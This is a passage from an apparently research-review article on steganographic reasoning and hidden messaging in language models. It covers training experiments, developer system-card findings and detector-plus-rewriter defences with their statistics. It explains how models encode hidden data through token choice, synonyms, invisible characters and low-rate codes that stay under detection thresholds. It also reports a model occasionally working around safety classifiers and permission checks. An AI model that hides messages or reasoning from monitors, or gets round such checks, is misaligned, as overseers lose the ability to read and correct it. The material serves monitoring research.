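| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Openly encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps. Models that learned hidden reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps for it as for hidden messaging.

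Hidden reasoning was easy when the visible task was a knapsack problem, in which the model chooses items that fit within a weight limit and can try several selections before settling on the best. Nobody expects a particular reason for each attempt, so the model can store a number by choosing which of the first few items to include. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 could do this without further training, given a description of the code and a few worked examples. It solved 92 per cent of 24-step hidden problems, compared with 46 per cent without any working. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to encode nine steps perfectly after about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model started using the code described in the prompt even when the researchers rewarded only the final answer.

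To check whether models used what they had written, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the middle of the hidden working. Most of the successful models carried the error forward, and the others lost track. None recovered the correct sequence after the first three or four positions. This is fairly good evidence that the hidden text was part of the calculation.

The results are reassuring about hidden reasoning in ordinary prose, but less so about agents that write software, since they make many arbitrary choices, such as variable names. The researchers also gave the strongest training to small and medium-sized models, because they couldn't afford to train frontier models. And they tested only fixed codes that a program could apply to existing text, which excluded codes that reword the answer. This exclusion may not matter much, because models that designed their own codes during reinforcement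 learning didn't do much better than chance at hidden reasoning.

### What developers have found in their own models

All of these results show what models can do when someone instructs or trains them to hide information, not how often they do so unprompted. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, but it could have gone unnoticed if the methods used to look for it rarely catch it.

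The most direct test by a developer is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic used 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from Mythos Preview's training to run the paraphrasing test described in the previous section, which *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) had applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, copies trained on the original reasoning succeeded about 86.4 per cent of the time and copies trained on paraphrased reasoning about 86.6 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when the reasoning was empty. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

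That conclusion is reasonable for mathematics, with some qualifications. Anthropic used an earlier version of the model, which had already been through most of its reinforcement learning. Five of the six codes that Anwar and colleagues planted in loan summaries survived a similar paraphraser largely intact. The comparison also assumes that a copy of the base model can learn to use a code from 9,000 examples. If it can't, both copies will do equally well even if the originals contained a code. Some of the models that Schulz and colleagues trained needed thousands of steps to learn hidden reasoning from correct examples.

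The test is also poorly suited to finding rare messages. If one piece of reasoning in 10,000 hid a message, a sample of 9,000 would contain 0.9 such pieces on average, too few to detect from an average success rate. The test would also miss a message to someone else that didn't help with the mathematics.

In a separate risk report on the same model, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. Training could therefore have rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked. Anthropic doesn't know whether this had a significant effect. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second such incident and argues that it considerably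 lowers confidence in the model's visible reasoning.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that shows why such an error matters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to follow a series of coin flips, and penalised it for naming the sides of the coin. In successful runs it began writing "R" for heads and "L" for tails, although nobody had suggested a code. When the researchers filled in the first letter themselves, regardless of the right answer, accuracy fell from 98 to about 55 per cent, so the model was relying on the letters. The monitor was only a list of banned words, and a person reading the text would have noticed the odd letters. The experiment shows that a penalty on reasoning can produce a code, but it doesn't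 show that this happened in Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a test of how well the model can control its chain of thought, but no test named as being for encoded content. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning and completing covert side tasks unnoticed, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Monitoring of internal use found no long-running deception, but in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks. Such workarounds differ from hidden messages, but their rarity suggests that an overseer may well have to deal with rates as low as one in 10,000.

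### When a rewriter depends on a detector

An overseer who can't examine every alarm could let software rewrite the flagged outputs automatically. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested such a pipeline on responses from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They made three stego versions of each clean response:

- In the first, a key splits the eight most likely next tokens into two groups, and each hidden bit determines which group the next token comes from. The encoding is therefore in the sampler.
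- In the second, a program replaces words in the finished text with synonyms, which carry between one and four bits in all.
- In the third, a program inserts invisible Unicode characters that carry eight bits.

The detector has access to the prompt and the response, but not to the model that wrote the response. It calculates 17 features using two separate small models. Ten of these describe how probable the text is under each model, including its perplexity, and five compare the two models' scores. The last two measure whether the response addresses the prompt and how much its meaning shifts when another model paraphrases it. A logistic regression combines the features into one score, and a separate scanner looks for invisible characters.

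Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on topics it had not seen in training, using 104 clean responses and the three stego versions of each. They set one threshold to keep false alarms near 1 per cent and another, more sensitive one to balance missed messages against false alarms. A small Gemma model then rewrote the flagged texts, while a program simply deleted any invisible characters. The table gives the number of messages, out of 104, that the receiver could no longer recover in full:

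| | Every text treated | Flagged texts only, sensitive setting | Flagged texts only, low-false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter could destroy 103 of the 104 synonym messages, but at the low-false-alarm setting the detector sent it only one. The detector also flagged one of the 104 clean texts, so an alarm at this setting was no evidence of a synonym message. At the sensitive setting, the detector flagged synonym texts about twice as often as clean ones. If one output in 10,000 hid such a message, an alarm would raise the probability only to about one in 5,000, and the rewriter would alter a third of all clean responses.

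This weakness is hard to see in the overall figures. At the low-false-alarm setting the detector caught half of the messages, but two thirds of those it caught were in texts with invisible characters, which a simple search can find. For messages hidden in the choice of tokens, the AUROC was 0.99, yet the detector missed more than half of them when false alarms had to be rare. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm among 104 clean texts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 5 per cent.

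Synonym messages are hard to detect because they change so little of the text. If two replacement words each add 3 nats of surprisal to a response of 250 tokens, the average rises by only 0.024 nats per token, much less than it normally varies between topics. The token-choice scheme affects nearly every word, so it shifts the average more.

Neither scheme preserves the model's distribution. If one did, the detector would flag its texts at the same rate as clean ones, so at the low-false-alarm setting about 99 per cent of its messages would reach the receiver unaltered. Rewriting every response would probably still destroy the messages, since the receiver has to rerun the model on the exact text. Active defences depend on finding a statistical difference only if a detector decides when to use them.

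Rewriting everything can damage innocent text. Dimgba and Williams judged the quality of the rewritten texts with the same Gemma model that rewrote them, which is a weak check on whether names, figures and instructions survived. An overseer's choice depends on how much such damage is acceptable. A company might rewrite all casual messages between its agents but could hardly do the same to contracts or code.

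### Pooling outputs from one source

An overseer can reduce false alarms by judging sources, such as a customer's account or a particular agent, instead of single outputs. Suppose a source hides messages in 5 per cent of its outputs, and the detector again flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag about 5.5 per cent of this source's outputs, or 11 in 200 on average, compared with two in 200 for an innocent source. An overseer who reports every source with seven or more alarms in 200 outputs would catch about 92 per cent of such sources and wrongly report about 0.4 per cent of innocent ones.

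If one source in 1,000 hides messages, only about 18 per cent of the reported sources will be hiding them. That is still about 20 times the 0.9 per cent in the first example, and a longer record would allow a higher threshold.

These figures depend on false alarms being spread randomly across innocent sources. If one customer writes about unusual topics or runs the model at a higher temperature, the detector might flag 5 per cent of that customer's clean outputs. More data would then make the overseer more confident in a false accusation. The safest comparison is with clean outputs from the same source or, if the overseer can't get them, from other sources that use the same model for similar work.

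A sender who expects pooling can hide less in each output. In the toy model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose that the sender uses the Huffman code at a small random fraction $r$ of the steps and samples normally at the rest. The divergence is then about $0.125r^2$ nats per token. Over $n$ tokens, the total stays at 0.1 nats, which limits any detector to about 61 per cent accuracy, if

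$$0.125\,r^2n=0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad rn=\sqrt{0.8\,n}$$

The sender can therefore use about 89 steps in 10,000 tokens and about 894 in a million. A hundred times as much text allows only ten times as much hidden data, so pooling severely limits even a careful sender whose scheme leaves a trace.

With a distribution-preserving scheme, the limit disappears. For independent outputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the evidence adds up as

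$$\ln\frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}$$

If $Q$ and $P$ are identical, every term is zero and so is the sum. The detector flags 1 per cent of the source's outputs whether or not they contain messages, so 10,000 outputs produce about 100 alarms. This holds as long as the sender uses fresh random-looking bits each time. Pooling can still strengthen evidence from outside the text, such as a partner's reactions over many replayed messages.
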